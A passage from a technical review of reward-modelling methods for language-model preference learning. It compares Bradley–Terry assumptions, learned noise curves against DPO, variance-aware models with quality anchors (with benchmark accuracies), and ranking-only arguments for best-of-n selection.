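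Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the stated amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because the distribution of those amounts is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the model describes the noise in repeated choices about one pair and doesn't predict how improvements vary from pair to pair.

Whitfill and Slocum's method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller. A labeller who is cautious about money would violate this assumption, and the amounts would then differ from vNM utilities. The payments were also hypothetical. For future work, they suggest deriving ratings from choices between lotteries, which would measure what the utility theorem requires.

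### Learning the shape of the noise

Kallus keeps ordinary comparisons but does not assume the logistic curve. The probability of choosing one response over another may be any increasing function of the difference in their rewards, and the method learns this function along with the policy.

Even if the curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities is unknown, comparisons can determine more than the order of the differences, because differences add. The step from A to C is the sum of the steps from A to B and from B to C. So if two candidate rewards both fit the data, and m converts one's differences into the other's, then m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). An increasing function with this property only multiplies by a constant. With at least three responses per prompt and enough variety among them, comparisons therefore determine the reward up to a single unit and a constant for each prompt.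 This is enough to determine the optimal policy under a fixed divergence limit.

Kallus tested several versions on simulated choices among ten actions, with 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs. When the noise was logistic, they all did well, as did DPO. As the noise moved away from the logistic curve, DPO got worse, while the version that estimates the curve by regression stayed the best. A test on a small Qwen3 language model with 5,000 prompts showed a similar pattern, but the preferences were again simulated and there were only four runs.

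This removes one assumption but keeps the more important one, that the same curve applies to every pair. Kallus's method would also give wrong results for the owner who finds cans easy to compare and days in the shed hard to compare, because that owner's choices fit a logistic curve perfectly.

### Anchors for the mean and spread

When people disagree about two responses, a Bradley–Terry model can represent this only by moving their rewards closer together. A richer model gives each response an average reward r and a spread s. The chance that people prefer the first of two responses then depends on

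(r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²).

Doubling every r and s, or adding a constant to every r, leaves this number unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes both the scale and the constant with two *anchors*, coarse labels that record whether a response passes a lower and a higher quality threshold.

Suppose we place the thresholds at 0 and 1, so the distance between them is the unit. If a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its average is 1, and 0 lies one spread below that average, so s = 1. If another response passes them 97.7% and 50% of the time, its average is also 1 but its spread is 0.5.

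Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on two benchmarks. A DeepSeek language model supplied the anchor labels.

| Dataset and benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Mean and spread | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
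| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Fixing the zero and unit can't have produced the large gains on RewardBench. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher average, and doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change that. The gains more likely came from the anchors, which added information about quality from a strong language model that the other methods didn't receive. The identification result is still useful when the size of the reward matters, as in training with a fixed penalty.

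### When a ranking is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward used to improve responses only has to rank them correctly. This is correct for *best-of-n* selection, in which a model generates several responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards leaves the pick unchanged.

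The reply doesn't cover training with a penalty. Changing the rewards of three responses from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 4 keeps their order, but at T = 1 it raises the tilt between the top two from 2.7 to 20. The reply also doesn't cover cases where a model must do worse on one prompt to do better on another, or where an action has an uncertain result. Kallus accepts that a policy trained to match only the direction of each preference may be best for a different reward from the true one, but still considers it valuable. Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment supports this, since comparisons alone were enough to find the preferred model in 83% of cases.
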